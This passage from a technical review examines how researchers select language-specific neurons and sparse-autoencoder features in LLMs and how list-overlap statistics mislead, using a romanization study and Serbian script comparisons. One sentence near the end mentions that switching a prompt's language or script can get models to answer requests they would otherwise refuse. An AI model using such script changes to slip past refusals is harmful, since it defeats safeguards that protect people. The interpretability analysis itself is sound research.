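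Step 3 removes all information about how often a neuron fires overall. One that fires on 60% of Hindi tokens and 6% of English tokens gets the same score as one that fires on 0.6% and 0.06%. A neuron that fires on a single French word and nothing else gets a perfect score of 0. The filter in step 5 removes such neurons. Its threshold was 0.515 in the largest Llama 2. Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, report thresholds of 0.531 for CodeLlama 7B and 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, and warn that LAPE depends heavily on such settings. At any of these thresholds, the filter would also remove a neuron that fired on half of all French tokens and nothing else.

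### The version for SAE features

These settings do not suit SAE features, because a sparse autoencoder keeps nearly all of its features at zero. The one that Verma and colleagues used for Llama-3.2-1B has about 131,000 features per layer and leaves only the 32 strongest active on each token, so the average feature is active on about 0.02% of tokens. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* therefore introduced SAE-LAPE, which computes the entropy in the same way but filters differently. Verma and colleagues use these settings:

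- A feature must be active in at least 98% of the examples in at least one language. In their romanization experiment, each example is a sentence.
- It must be active on at least 10% of the tokens in that language.
- It belongs to every language in which its activation probability is at least 0.8 times its highest probability in any language.

The first condition favours features tied to a language or script over features tied to a topic, since hardly any topic comes up in 98% of sentences. The third condition determines how exclusive a feature has to be. Suppose a feature is active on 30% of English tokens and 20% of Spanish ones. The Spanish rate is two thirds of the maximum, so at a ratio of 0.8 the feature counts as English only. The original SAE-LAPE used a ratio of 0.5, which would assign the feature to both languages. It then kept only features assigned to a single language.

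*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* used that ratio and found 540 language-specific features among about two million in Llama 3.2 1B. Across 15 languages and 16 layers, that is about two per language in each layer. Two lists of two features can only have a Jaccard similarity of 0, 1/3 or 1, so changing a single feature can greatly change the result for one language in one layer. A ratio of 0.8 should produce longer lists, but Verma and colleagues also found very few SAE features for some languages in Gemma and warn that the overlap estimates for those languages are unstable.

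Hard thresholds add to the instability. Verma and colleagues romanized 997 sentences, so a 98% threshold requires a feature to be active in at least 978 of them. A feature that is active in 978 Devanagari sentences and 977 romanized ones meets the threshold only in Devanagari.

An SAE feature can also become inactive even though its own signal has not weakened. Only the 32 strongest features stay active on each token, so a Hindi feature can be cut if an unusual spelling strongly activates other features. Gemma's SAEs have no such limit, but Verma and colleagues imposed one of 200. Recording the feature's strength before this cut would show whether it weakened or was only outranked by other features.

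### One list or two

In a fixed-set design, the researcher selects units once, on native-script text, and then measures the same units on transliterated text. For example, a unit might respond to 60% of Hindi tokens in Devanagari and 45% in Latin script. Comparing the two rates shows directly whether the unit still responds to Hindi when the script changes.

Researchers should select units on one set of sentences and measure them on another. A unit is selected partly because it happened to be active on the selection sentences, so it will tend to be active less often on any new text. If the researcher compares the selection sentences with new romanized ones, this decline will look like an effect of the script.

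A fixed set contains only units that were selective on native text, so it misses any unit that responds only to romanized Hindi. The researcher can find these units by selecting a second set on romanized text and measuring it on Devanagari.

*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Deng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) tested a fixed set of features on sentences that mix languages. It selected features using text in one language at a time, then measured them on nouns at the end of a sentence in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, Spanish features responded only weakly to Korean nouns on their own, but more strongly to the same nouns after a Spanish opening. The nouns are in Korean letters in both cases, so the features must also be responding to the words before them. The test used only five sentences per language, but it measured the same features on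 the same word in two settings, which a comparison of two lists of features cannot do.

In a re-selection design, the researcher runs the whole selection procedure separately on the native and the transliterated text and compares the resulting lists. Verma and colleagues did this with the native text and both of their romanized versions. The design treats the scripts equally and can find units that become selective only in romanized text. Its weakness is that a unit's place on the list depends on its response to every language in the comparison set, not just the language in question, and on how other units score.

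### How a unit can leave a list without changing

Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of English tokens, 20% of Spanish tokens, and 2% of tokens in each of Hindi and Russian. A researcher then romanizes the Hindi and Russian text, and the neuron's activation rate rises to 15% in both languages.

| Version | English | Spanish | Hindi | Russian | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All languages in native script | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
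| Hindi and Russian romanized | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.34 |

The effective number of languages rises from 2.6 to 3.8. If the lowest 1% of neurons have entropies below 1.0, the neuron is on the first list but not the second. A comparison of the English lists would count it as a lost English neuron, although the English text and the neuron's response to it are the same. The rates in the table are too low to pass the usual filter, but doubling all of them leaves both entropies unchanged, so the same can happen to a neuron that is active on 60% of English tokens.

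The neuron in the example responds to Latin-script text in several languages, which suggests that it is partly a script unit. But the evidence for this is its rates on Hindi and Russian, which the two English lists do not include.

The same mechanism can make a true language unit look tied to its script. Another invented neuron is active on 60% of Hindi tokens in either script. In native-script text, it is also active on 10% of Marathi tokens and 2% each of English and Russian tokens, giving an entropy of 0.64. If the model separates Hindi from Marathi less well in romanized text, the rate on Marathi might rise to 40%, which would raise the entropy to 0.84. With a cut-off between these two values, the neuron would leave the Hindi list even though it responds to Hindi equally in both scripts.

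Comparing lists of selected units can also miss a real change. An SAE feature that is active on 40% of tokens in Devanagari Hindi, 12% in romanized Hindi and at most 1% in any other language can meet all of Verma and colleagues' conditions in both scripts. It would count as shared between the scripts, even though its activation rate is 70% lower in romanized Hindi.

The problem in the table affects SAE features less. Verma and colleagues list a 1% entropy cut-off for neurons but none for SAE features, whose membership depends on the 0.8 ratio. A feature with the rates in the table would stay on the English list, because 0.15 is half of the maximum. It would leave the list if its rate on romanized Hindi rose above 0.375, because 0.30 would then be less than 0.8 of the maximum.

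Repeating the selection also moves the cut-offs. The 95th percentile may be higher or lower in the second run, so a neuron close to the threshold can cross it even if its own behavior stays the same. Because the list always contains 1% of the neurons, a neuron can also lose its place when another's score improves.

How easily English neurons can be found can depend on which languages English is compared with. Tang and colleagues found only 836 English neurons in the largest Llama 2 model, compared with 6,154 for Spanish, and it is generally hard to find neurons whose removal harms English but leaves other human languages intact. Kargaran and colleagues had little trouble finding English neurons when the other languages in the set were programming languages. They had more difficulty with languages such as C# and Java, which resemble several others in that set. The studies used different models,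 so the contrast is only suggestive.

The simplest fix is to romanize only the language under test and keep the numerical cut-offs from the native run. A Hindi neuron's score can then change only through its response to Hindi. The other languages' lists can still change, however. With only Hindi romanized, the entropy of the English neuron in the table still rises to 1.16. Publishing the activation probabilities along with the lists would let readers check where each change came from.

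A researcher can also select neurons using one language alone, without a comparison set. As a baseline, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* takes all neurons that are active throughout every sentence of a language. The resulting lists are long and overlap across languages because they include neurons that are active on nearly any text, so high overlap between two scripts would be weak evidence that the neurons follow the language.

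### Reading Jaccard similarity

Jaccard similarity is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on either. Suppose two lists have *k* units each and share a fraction *o* of them. They have *ok* units in common and 2*k* − *ok* between them, so

J = *o* / (2 − *o*), and in reverse *o* = 2J / (1 + J).

| Jaccard similarity | Share of each list that is also on the other |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% |
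| 0.3 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.7 | 82% |

The choice of measure can change how large an overlap seems. A Jaccard similarity of 0.3 means that almost half of each list also appears on the other, though the number may suggest near-total separation. In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) looked for the 500 neurons in a small multilingual model that best detect a concept such as "earthquake", separately for each language. On average, two languages shared about one sixth of these neurons, which the researchers call substantial. The same overlap is a Jaccard similarity of 0.09.

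The formula holds only for lists of equal size. If one list is much shorter, the similarity is low even when the longer list contains all of it. Tang and colleagues' 836 English neurons could all be among the 6,082 French ones, and the similarity would still be only 0.14. Low overlap with English is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the English list. Kargaran and colleagues avoid the problem by selecting the same number of neurons, about 400, for every language. When the sizes differ, it helps to report both the percentage of the native-script list that is also in the romanized list and the percentage of the romanized list that is also in the native-script list.

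### What chance alone would produce

Two lists share some units by accident. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, derive the expected similarity of two independent random sets. If the sets contain fractions *a* and *b* of all units, it is

E(J) = *ab* / (*a* + *b* − *ab*).

If two lists each contain a random 1% of a model's neurons, their expected Jaccard overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons on either list) is 0.0001 / 0.0199, or about 0.005. In the largest Llama 2, each list would contain about 23,000 neurons, and the two would have about 230 in common.

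Nearly any result exceeds this chance level. By Chung and colleagues' variance formula, a similarity of 0.006 between two such lists would already be three standard deviations above chance. In a model with millions of neurons, statistical significance is therefore very easy to reach.

The filter also raises the true chance level. Some neurons are active on a large share of tokens in any text, so they can pass the filter in both runs. If the same 10% of neurons pass both times, the selected 1% of all neurons is a tenth of that pool. Two random draws of that size from the pool would have an expected similarity of 0.053, about ten times the simple estimate.

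The percentile rule limits how large the pool can be. It places 5% of all neuron-language combinations above the threshold, so with seven languages, between 5% and 35% of neurons pass in at least one. The share is 5% if the same neurons pass in every language and 35% if no neuron passes in more than one. The expected similarity is then between 0.014 and 0.11 if both runs have the same pool, and lower if the pools differ.

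The similarity expected by chance also varies by layer. In the largest Llama 2, which has about 29,000 neurons per layer, Tang and colleagues found about 7,000 language-specific neurons in the second layer but only about 100 in each layer from the fifth to the 47th. If two lists of these sizes, each combining all languages, were drawn at random, their expected similarity would be 0.14 in the second layer and less than 0.002 in the middle layers. A curve of similarity by layer could therefore rise and fall only because the number of selected neurons changes.

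A permutation test takes account of the filter and the layers together:

1. For each script, record which units passed the filter, their layers and roughly how often they were active.
2. From each of these pools, draw a random list with as many units per layer, and in each band of activity, as the real list has.
3. Compute the Jaccard similarity of the two random lists.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The average is the chance level, and the share of random pairs at least as similar as the real pair is the *p*-value.

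Geneticists use the same approach. *Behavioral screening defines the molecular Parkinsonism-related subgroups in Drosophila* compares groups of fruit-fly genes with 10,000 sets of random groups of the same sizes. *Integration of heterogeneous functional genomics data in gerontology research* draws its random samples from the gene lists in its own database, which is like drawing units from the filtered pool instead of the whole model.

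For lists of equal size, a researcher can also use an index that corrects for chance. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) names Kuncheva's index and the Jaccard measure as the most widely accepted ways to compare such lists. Kuncheva's index is

(*rd* − *k*²) / (*k*(*d* − *k*)),

where *r* is the number of shared units, *k* the length of each list and *d* the size of the pool. It is 0 at the chance level and 1 for identical lists. Suppose two lists of 1,000 neurons from a pool of 10,000 share 460 neurons. The Jaccard similarity is 0.30 and Kuncheva's index is 0.40. If the pool had only 2,000 neurons, the Jaccard similarity would be the same, but the index would be −0.08, slightly worse than chance.

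### The ceiling and other controls

Even two lists from the same language in the same script will not match perfectly. To find the realistic maximum overlap, the researcher splits the native-script sentences in half, runs the selection on each half and compares the lists. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) similarly repeats its selection on random resamples of the data and compares the resulting lists with both the Jaccard measure and a chance-corrected index.

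For a fair comparison, the lists for the two scripts should also come from half the sentences, since smaller samples give noisier lists. Suppose 75% of units reappear between two native halves, 46% between a native half and a romanized half, and 10% between random lists. The overlap between scripts is then (46 − 10) / (75 − 10), or 55% of the way from chance to the 75% ceiling. Without the ceiling, the change of script would seem to explain why 54% of units don't reappear, but about half of that loss occurs even when the script stays the same.

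Verma and colleagues' word-order experiment provides a rough substitute. They shuffled the words in each sentence and repeated the selection. The similarity between the two selections often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. The procedure can therefore find mostly the same units twice when the words and letters stay the same, but this is an easier test than comparing two different halves. For some languages the experiment also used two further datasets, so its lists of units may be more stable than those from the 997 romanized sentences.

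Languages already written in Latin script can be used to test for the comparison-set problem. English text is the same in both runs, and so is Spanish if the romanized version keeps its accents. Each neuron therefore responds to these texts the same way in both runs. If the English or Spanish list still changes, the cause must be the other languages or the recomputed cut-offs. The size of that change indicates how much of the turnover in the Hindi list could have the same cause.

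Unrelated sentences are the right baseline when a study compares the units active on individual sentences, as Karne's does. Some features are active on nearly any text, so even two unrelated Serbian sentences in the same script will share them. The overlap between the Latin and Cyrillic versions of a sentence is evidence about the sentence itself only if it is clearly larger than this baseline. A second baseline compares the sentence with an unrelated one in the other script.

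Overlap between two scripts of one language should also be compared with overlap between different languages that share a script. The Swedish and Danish neurons that Gurgurov and colleagues identified have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.61, calculated from their counts. Dutch and Afrikaans, which share 250 neurons, reach about 0.50. Related languages with the same alphabet can therefore overlap heavily, so a similarity of 0.5 between Hindi in Devanagari and romanized Hindi would not by itself show that the shared neurons represent Hindi. True Hindi units should also overlap much more with the units for romanized Hindi than with those for romanized Marathi.

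Lists and activation rates both ignore how strongly a unit responds. A neuron can be active on half of the tokens in both scripts but average 3.0 in one and 0.5 in the other. Deng and colleagues instead score a feature by its mean activation in one language minus the average of its means in the others. One feature in Gemma 2 2B averages 16.51 on Chinese, 4.69 on Japanese, 2.49 on Korean and zero on English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its score for Chinese is about 15.4. This score also depends on which languages are compared, and it would be 11.8 if Japanese were the only other language.

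*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and compares the full range of a neuron's values in each language, including negative ones. Many current models use an activation function that lets small negative values through, so a neuron that LAPE counts as inactive still affects the output. The method measures how much two languages' distributions overlap:

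S = ∫ min(*f*₁(*v*), *f*₂(*v*)) d*v*,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the distributions of the neuron's value *v*. The overlap is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. The method then splits the languages into the two groups that differ most clearly and selects the neuron if no language in one group overlaps much with any language in the other.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the English neurons this method identified harmed the model's English, while removing those that LAPE assigned to English had no measurable effect. The method also classified 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese as shared with other languages, most often with Japanese alone. The same overlap measure would suit the transliteration test well because it can compare a neuron's values on Hindi in Devanagari and in Latin script without an activity cut-off or any other languages.

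Activation strength isn't necessarily a better measure than activation rate. When Tang and colleagues computed the entropy from mean activation values instead of activation probabilities, the neurons selected for one language had a larger effect on other languages. A few very large values can dominate a mean, so it is safest to report both rates and strengths.

Within each block, Llama and similar newer models multiply act(*x* W₁), element by element, by a second set of values, *x* W₃. LAPE uses only the first factor. If a change of script altered only the second, the neuron could appear stable while its contribution to the model changed. Recording the product as well would reveal the change.

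### Which results support which verdict

The fixed set shows what individual units do, and comparing the two lists shows whether the selection finds different units in the second script. Together with the controls, these results support the following conclusions.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The selected units are about as active in the second script and much less active on a related language in either script | The units follow the language |
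| The units fall silent in the second script but stay active on another language in the first, and the model understands both versions | The units follow the script or its tokens |
| The units remain active in the second script but are clearly weaker, and the model understands both versions | Both script and language affect the units |
| The two lists share little, but the units from the first list stay active in the second script | The comparison set or the cut-offs explain the low overlap |
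| The two lists share little, and so do lists from two halves of the native text | The selection is too unstable for a verdict |
| The lists for unchanged languages differ about as much as those for the romanized ones | Re-selection alone could explain the difference |
| The overlap between scripts is high, but no higher than with a related language in the second script | The shared units are not specific to the language |
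| The units fall silent, and the model also translates the second version poorly | Unfamiliar text may be the cause, so the test is inconclusive |

The split halves also help define "about as active" in practice. If a unit's rate typically differs by five percentage points between two halves of the native text, a four-point difference between scripts is no evidence of an effect, but a 30-point difference clearly is.

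The first three verdicts apply to individual units, and a list of several hundred will usually contain units of each kind. The number of units in each category is more informative than the average across them. For example, if half of the Hindi neurons respond equally in both scripts and the other half stop responding in Latin script, the average rate falls by 50%, just as it would if every neuron had become half as active. The counts describe only what the units respond to. Finding out what they control requires changing them and observing the model's output.

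## Romanized Hindi, Russian and other languages: what happened to the selected units

Verma and colleagues published their romanization experiment in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting. It covers eleven languages. Hindi and Marathi normally use Devanagari, Russian and Bulgarian use Cyrillic, and Bengali, Urdu, Chinese, Japanese and Korean each have their own script. English and Spanish already use Latin letters. Verma and colleagues conclude that language-associated units mainly encode the written form of a text. The lists of selected units change a great deal after romanization, but the selection method itself produces some of that change.

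### How far the lists changed

Verma and colleagues ran the whole selection procedure separately on native-script text, romanized text with diacritics, and romanized text without them. Each run produced a list of neurons and a list of SAE features for every language. They worked mainly with Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, and repeated the core comparisons in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

If the units followed Hindi in any script, the three Hindi lists would be nearly the same. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lists shared few neurons and few SAE features. However, the diagrams that show this include only units assigned to three languages or fewer, so they can omit a unit that still responds to Hindi. For example, a unit assigned to Hindi and Marathi in the native-script run might be assigned to Hindi, Marathi, Bengali and Urdu in the romanized run. It would then be missing from the romanized Hindi list because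 four languages exceeds the limit.

The limit does not explain the main result, because a second comparison included all language-associated units and also found little overlap. The Jaccard similarity between native and romanized lists was typically below 0.3, and only Spanish scored higher. The last column of the table below converts each value into the share of one list that also appears on the other, assuming the lists are equally long.

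| Comparison | Jaccard similarity | Share of each list on the other |
|---|---|---|
| Native and romanized, most languages | below 0.3 | below 46% |
| Native and romanized, average in Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.11 | about 20% |
| Native and romanized, average in Llama-3-8B | about 0.25 | about 40% |
| Normal and shuffled word order, average | about 0.60 | about 75% |
| Romanized text and English | near 0 | near 0 |

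Verma and colleagues plot the similarity for each language but give no separate numbers for Hindi, Marathi, Urdu, Russian or Bulgarian. They also don't say whether the averages cover neurons, SAE features or both, so these values are only a rough guide.

The average overlap more than doubles from the smaller Llama model to the larger one. Verma and colleagues stress that 0.25 is still low and take it as a sign that separate processing of each script is a lasting property of the models. But the larger model also translates romanized text much better. If unfamiliar spelling caused part of the low overlap in the smaller model, overlap should rise as translation improves, and it did. Two averages aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because the models also differ in other ways. The strongest evidence against it comes from Gemma-2-9B, which translates romanized Russian almost as well as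 Cyrillic but still has low overlap between the two lists.

The two romanized versions share a language and a script and differ only in diacritics, but their lists of selected units overlapped only slightly more with each other than with the native-script lists. If a change of script had a large effect of its own, beyond the effect of any unfamiliar or altered spelling, the two romanized lists should overlap with each other much more than either does with the native-script list. The small difference suggests that many of the units depend on particular spellings or tokens rather than on the script as a whole.

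Verma and colleagues call this pattern capacity fragmentation, meaning that the model uses separate features for different written forms of the same language. That may explain why the three lists differ. It is also possible that many of the same units respond to all three versions but score well enough to be selected in only one.

### Shuffled words as a comparison

Verma and colleagues also tested shuffled sentences, which break up the grammar but keep the words and letters. For this experiment, they supplemented the 997 FLORES+ sentences with 1,000 examples each from two other multilingual datasets, XNLI and PAWS-X, in the languages those datasets cover.

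The neuron lists stayed fairly similar in every language. SAE feature overlap often exceeded 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, which in the study include Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Korean and the Cyrillic languages. Several Latin-script languages had less stable SAE features in Llama-3.2-1B, but not in Gemma-2-2B. Verma and colleagues infer that the units depend more on letters and words than on syntax.

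This is a reasonable inference for Russian, Bulgarian and Korean. For Chinese, Japanese and Thai, it depends on how the program separated words, which the study doesn't describe. Writers of these languages don't normally put spaces between words, so a program that split sentences only at spaces would have left most Chinese sentences nearly intact. The two lists would then match because the two texts were nearly the same.

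The gap between 0.60 and 0.11 shows that rerunning the selection doesn't by itself produce a mostly new list, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the script. After shuffling, Hindi is still in Devanagari, Russian is still in Cyrillic, and English still shares its script with only some of the other languages. Romanization puts all eleven languages in Latin script, which changes the comparison set for every neuron, and shuffling can't measure the effect of that change.

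Shuffling changed which of the less stable SAE features in the Latin-script languages passed the selection, but the overall distributions of activation probability and entropy were almost identical before and after. So the set of selected features can change while average behaviour stays almost the same, although averages may hide opposite changes in individual features.

### English neurons that left the list

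Verma and colleagues romanized only the non-Latin languages, so any change in the units selected for English must come from re-selection itself.

The list of selected English neurons changed between the native and romanized runs, even though the English input was the same in both. In their later intervention experiments, Verma and colleagues divide neurons into an "overlap" group, selected in both runs, and an "only-native" group, selected only in the native run. They report results for an only-native English group in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They define only-native neurons as active only on native-script input, but that cannot be true of the English ones, which responded to English identically in both runs. Some of these neurons clearly matter for English, since replacing their activations made Llama-3.2-1B noticeably worse at predicting English text.

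A neuron that detects Latin script would behave this way. In the native run, English and Spanish are the only languages in Latin letters. If the neuron fires equally on both and on nothing else, its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69, and it is a strong candidate for the English and Spanish lists. If it fires equally on all eleven languages in the romanized run, its entropy is ln 11, or 2.40, the maximum for eleven languages, and LAPE rejects it.

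The same mechanism undermines one of the study's main claims. Verma and colleagues found almost no overlap between the units for romanized text and those for English. They conclude that romanization does not make the model treat Hindi or Russian more like English, and that romanized text has its own isolated representation. But a unit that responds to English and to all the romanized languages scores poorly in the romanized run, so LAPE leaves it off the romanized lists, and the comparison therefore excludes the units that would show such a convergence.

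The near-zero overlap means the study found few units that responded only to English and romanized Hindi, since such units would have low entropy and could appear on both lists. A better test of convergence would measure the English neurons from the native run on Hindi in both scripts. If many were more active on romanized Hindi than on Hindi in Devanagari, the model would be processing romanized Hindi more like English in at least one respect.

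Verma and colleagues don't give the sizes of the two English groups, so readers can't calculate from the published text how much of the English list was replaced when the units were selected again. That figure would be easy to report, and it would be the best available estimate of how much the lists change when the text stays the same.

### What Spanish adds

Spanish is nearly a second unchanged language. The procedure may have stripped its accents, but its translation scores in the two smaller models differ by 0.01 between the "native" and "romanized" versions, so almost all of the text must have stayed the same.

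In Llama-3.2-1B, only Spanish had clearly higher overlap. This is important evidence for the study's conclusion because Spanish went through the same re-selection, against the same ten other languages, as Hindi and Russian did. If re-selection alone had caused the low overlap, the Spanish lists should have changed about as much as the rest. They changed less, so the new spelling of Hindi, Russian and the others must have caused part of the difference.

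The results for Llama-3-8B, the larger model, are less clear. Verma and colleagues write that low overlap persists even for well-resourced languages "like Russian and Spanish". Low overlap for Russian supports their argument, but for Spanish it would count against it, because Spanish spelling hardly changed, so the change could hardly have caused the low overlap. They give no value for Spanish, so it is unclear whether they meant that its overlap was as low as Russian's or only that it was less than perfect.

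A researcher also cannot simply subtract the English or Spanish turnover from the Hindi result, because English turnover may exaggerate the problem for Hindi. Re-selection most affects units that detect Latin script, which can be on the native English list but are very unlikely to be on the native Hindi list.

The Hindi list faces a different risk, which is that a Hindi neuron may begin to respond to other South Asian languages once they are all in one alphabet. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) notes that Hindi and Urdu, which readers and software can normally tell apart by script, become highly confusable in everyday romanization. A neuron that fired on Hindi alone in the native run might fire on both after romanization, which would raise its entropy from 0 to as much as 0.69. The effect is probably smaller with ICU's conversion than with everyday spelling,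 because ICU converts letter by letter and does not restore the short vowels that Urdu writers leave out.

### Other evidence on re-selection

If these new responses were common, they would tend to raise the entropy of neurons after romanization, but Verma and colleagues report that entropy fell in the neurons they selected, strongly in Gemma-2-2B and only mildly in Llama-3.2-1B. Activation probabilities rose by similar amounts in both models. The same shifts appeared among only the neurons selected in both runs. For SAE features, the direction of the shifts varied across settings.

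This counts against romanization having made neurons less selective in general, but it doesn't show what happened to the neurons that dropped out, because those selected in both runs are by definition the ones that kept a low entropy. The complete lists have a similar bias, since each run keeps only the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

The selected neurons' entropies fell to a lower range, so the cut-off probably became stricter. This also suggests that the 1% quota pushed some neurons off the list even though they hadn't changed. The published statistics describe groups of neurons, so we can't tell from them how often this happened.

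SAE features provide somewhat better evidence than neurons that the written form matters, because their selection depends less on an entropy ranking. If the ranking were the main cause of low overlap, SAE features should have been much more stable than neurons, but their overlap was also low. SAE selection also has weaknesses, including strict activity thresholds and very short lists for some languages. But the two methods have different faults and both produced low overlap, so it is harder to attribute the whole result to either method's faults.

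The evidence supports a strong dependence on written form. Overlap was higher in Spanish, whose spelling barely changed, than in the languages whose text the researchers rewrote. SAE features showed the same pattern as neurons, and removing diacritics alone changed many of the selected units. The stronger claim, that these units do not represent language identity at all, needs evidence about individual units. A Hindi neuron missing from the romanized list may have stopped activating on romanized Hindi, or it may have stayed fully active and dropped off the list for one of the reasons above.

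The data for telling these apart should already exist, because computing LAPE requires recording each neuron's activation probability in every language and every run. A researcher could take the neurons on the native Hindi list and look up their probabilities for romanized Hindi, romanized Marathi and English. This would turn the study into a fixed-set design without a new experiment.

Verma and colleagues also make no comparison with informal spelling. They include Dakshina, which contains romanizations by native speakers, as supplementary material for the South Asian languages, but they report no separate overlap values for it. Those values would show whether a Hindi neuron that does not respond to *jabaki* responds to the more usual *jabki*.

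### Are the shared units more than chance?

The study's abstract describes the native and romanized representations as "near-disjoint". How accurate this description is depends on how many units two lists would share by chance.

A rough estimate is possible for the neurons of Llama-3.2-1B. The model has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 in total, and LAPE keeps 1% of them, about 1,310. Suppose that each belongs to an average of 1.5 languages, as in the earlier study by Tang and colleagues. The eleven lists then contain about 180 neurons each. The activity filter lets through 5% of all neuron-language combinations, so an average language has about 6,550 candidates. If both runs draw 180 neurons at random from the same candidates, they will share about

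180² / 6,550 ≈ 5 neurons,

which is a Jaccard similarity of 0.014. The reported average of 0.11 corresponds to about 36 shared neurons, seven times as many.

Real lists aren't spread evenly over the layers, which raises the similarity expected by chance. But chance alone would produce a similarity of 0.11 only if each language had about 900 candidates instead of 6,550. So the overlap is probably not due to chance, provided the reported average applies to neurons.

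The overlap between the lists after shuffling, about 75%, can serve as a rough ceiling, and chance alone would give about 3%. Romanization left an overlap of 20% in Llama-3.2-1B, roughly a quarter of the way from chance to the ceiling. In Llama-3-8B it left 40%, about half of the way. The chance level is about the same in the larger model because the lists and the pool of candidates both grow with the number of neurons. "Near-disjoint" is therefore a fair description of the lists in the smaller model, but it overstates their separation in the larger one.

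A shared neuron isn't necessarily a language neuron. It might be active on both Hindi and Marathi in either script, or it might respond to something that romanization doesn't change, such as digits. But digits occur in all eleven languages, so a neuron that responded only to them would have high entropy and would rarely be selected.

### What the surviving units have in common

Verma and colleagues looked for a property that sets the shared units apart. They used lang2vec, a database that describes languages by features such as family membership, word order and sound system. For each unit they computed its average activation in every language and tested how well this one number predicts each feature:

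*y* = *βx* + *ε*

Here *x* is the unit's average activation in a language and *y* is the value of one feature, such as whether the language belongs to the Slavic family. They fitted *β* on four fifths of the languages and tested the prediction on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every language had been in the test group. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average. For each unit, they kept the best score in each of three feature groups: family, syntax and phonology.

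Units selected in both the native and the romanized run had the highest scores. This was true of neurons and SAE features in both smaller models, though the differences were small among Gemma-2-2B's neurons. Units selected in only one run scored lower, and Gemma's native-only neurons sometimes fell below the baseline. The baseline is unclear because the study describes it in one place as all the selected neurons pooled and in another as all the neurons in a layer.

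In the word-shuffling experiment, neurons selected in both runs scored about the same as those selected in only one, and SAE features selected in both runs scored lower. This counts against the explanation that stable units generally score higher, perhaps because their activations are less noisy. Surviving a change of script therefore seems to be related to the similarities between languages in a way that surviving a change of word order is not.

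The units selected in both runs scored higher than the native-only group, and script detection is a weak explanation for this. Script and family often go together, since Russian and Bulgarian are the only Cyrillic languages in the set and also the only Slavic ones. A neuron that merely detected Cyrillic letters would therefore predict perfectly which of the eleven languages are Slavic. But it should stop firing when the text is romanized, which would put it in the native-only group and raise that group's score.

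Shared vocabulary is a more serious alternative explanation. Russian and Bulgarian share many word roots, which still look similar in Latin letters. A unit that responds to these roots in both scripts would also predict family membership, without representing anything about grammar. It would abstract from script by linking the Cyrillic and Latin spellings of a root, but it would be responding to words rather than to the language as a whole.

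The makeup of the groups could also affect the scores. English and Spanish text was the same or nearly the same in both runs, so units for these languages were the most likely to be selected twice. They may be overrepresented among the shared units, and the high scores may partly reflect what distinguishes English and Spanish from the other nine languages. Separate results for the units shared by native and romanized Hindi, or by native and romanized Russian, would avoid this problem.

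The probe also had few languages to test on. If it used the same eleven, each test group held only two or three, too few for a reliable R². Picking the best-scoring of many features then favours chance matches. This problem affects every group of units, so it doesn't by itself explain the difference between them, but it makes the individual scores hard to interpret. The safest reading is that the units selected in both scripts differ systematically from the rest and would be the first place to look for units that follow a language.

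### Links between scripts outside the selected lists

Verma and colleagues examined only the feed-forward blocks. Even if the lists of language-associated units differ, a model could connect the two spellings of a word in its attention blocks, or through neurons that are active in so many languages that LAPE ignores them.

*RomanLens* (2025) found evidence of such a connection by a different method. It decoded a model's internal states into words as the model completed text in languages with non-Latin scripts. Romanized forms of words appeared in the last layers, even though the model was producing native script. The study proposes that romanization is an intermediate step between a concept and its native spelling. It didn't track selected neurons across scripts, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the low overlap. But its results make it unlikely that the two written forms are isolated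 from each other throughout the model.

Verma and colleagues cite *RomanLens* and other studies, including one by Trinley and colleagues (2025) of the multilingual model Aya-23, as evidence that a change of script can send the same words along different internal paths. Earlier researchers had found that changing the language or script of a prompt can get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse, and Verma and colleagues propose that the altered prompt may reach different units. They did not test this on harmful requests. Their romanized sentences came from an ordinary translation dataset, so the link to refusals remains a hypothesis.

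## Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic: what stayed the same

Serbian is written in both Cyrillic and Latin script, so switching scripts doesn't produce unfamiliar spellings the way romanizing Hindi does. In two 2026 studies, Karne found that most of the SAE features active on a Serbian sentence in Cyrillic were also active on the same sentence in Latin script. Verma and colleagues found little overlap between their lists of language-associated units before and after romanization. Both findings can be correct, because Karne compared all the features active on a sentence, while Verma and colleagues compared only units that respond to few languages.

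### One sentence, two scripts, five models

Karne's first study, from March 2026, is listed by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It starts from 30 English sentences on everyday and abstract topics and adds a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each, making 90 sentences of 7 to 13 words. All 90 exist in English, Latin Serbian and Cyrillic Serbian.

Karne ran these texts through five models from Google's Gemma 3 family, with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. He took the hidden state at the last token of each sentence, at three or four layers in each model, and passed it through a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. For each pair of sentences, he computed the Jaccard similarity between the two sets of active features. He did not filter the features, so a feature counts whether it responds to Serbian, to the weather or to the end of a sentence.

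The last column below converts each average into the share of one set that also appears in the other, assuming the two sets are the same size.

| Pair of sentences | Mean Jaccard similarity | Share of each set in the other |
|---|---|---|
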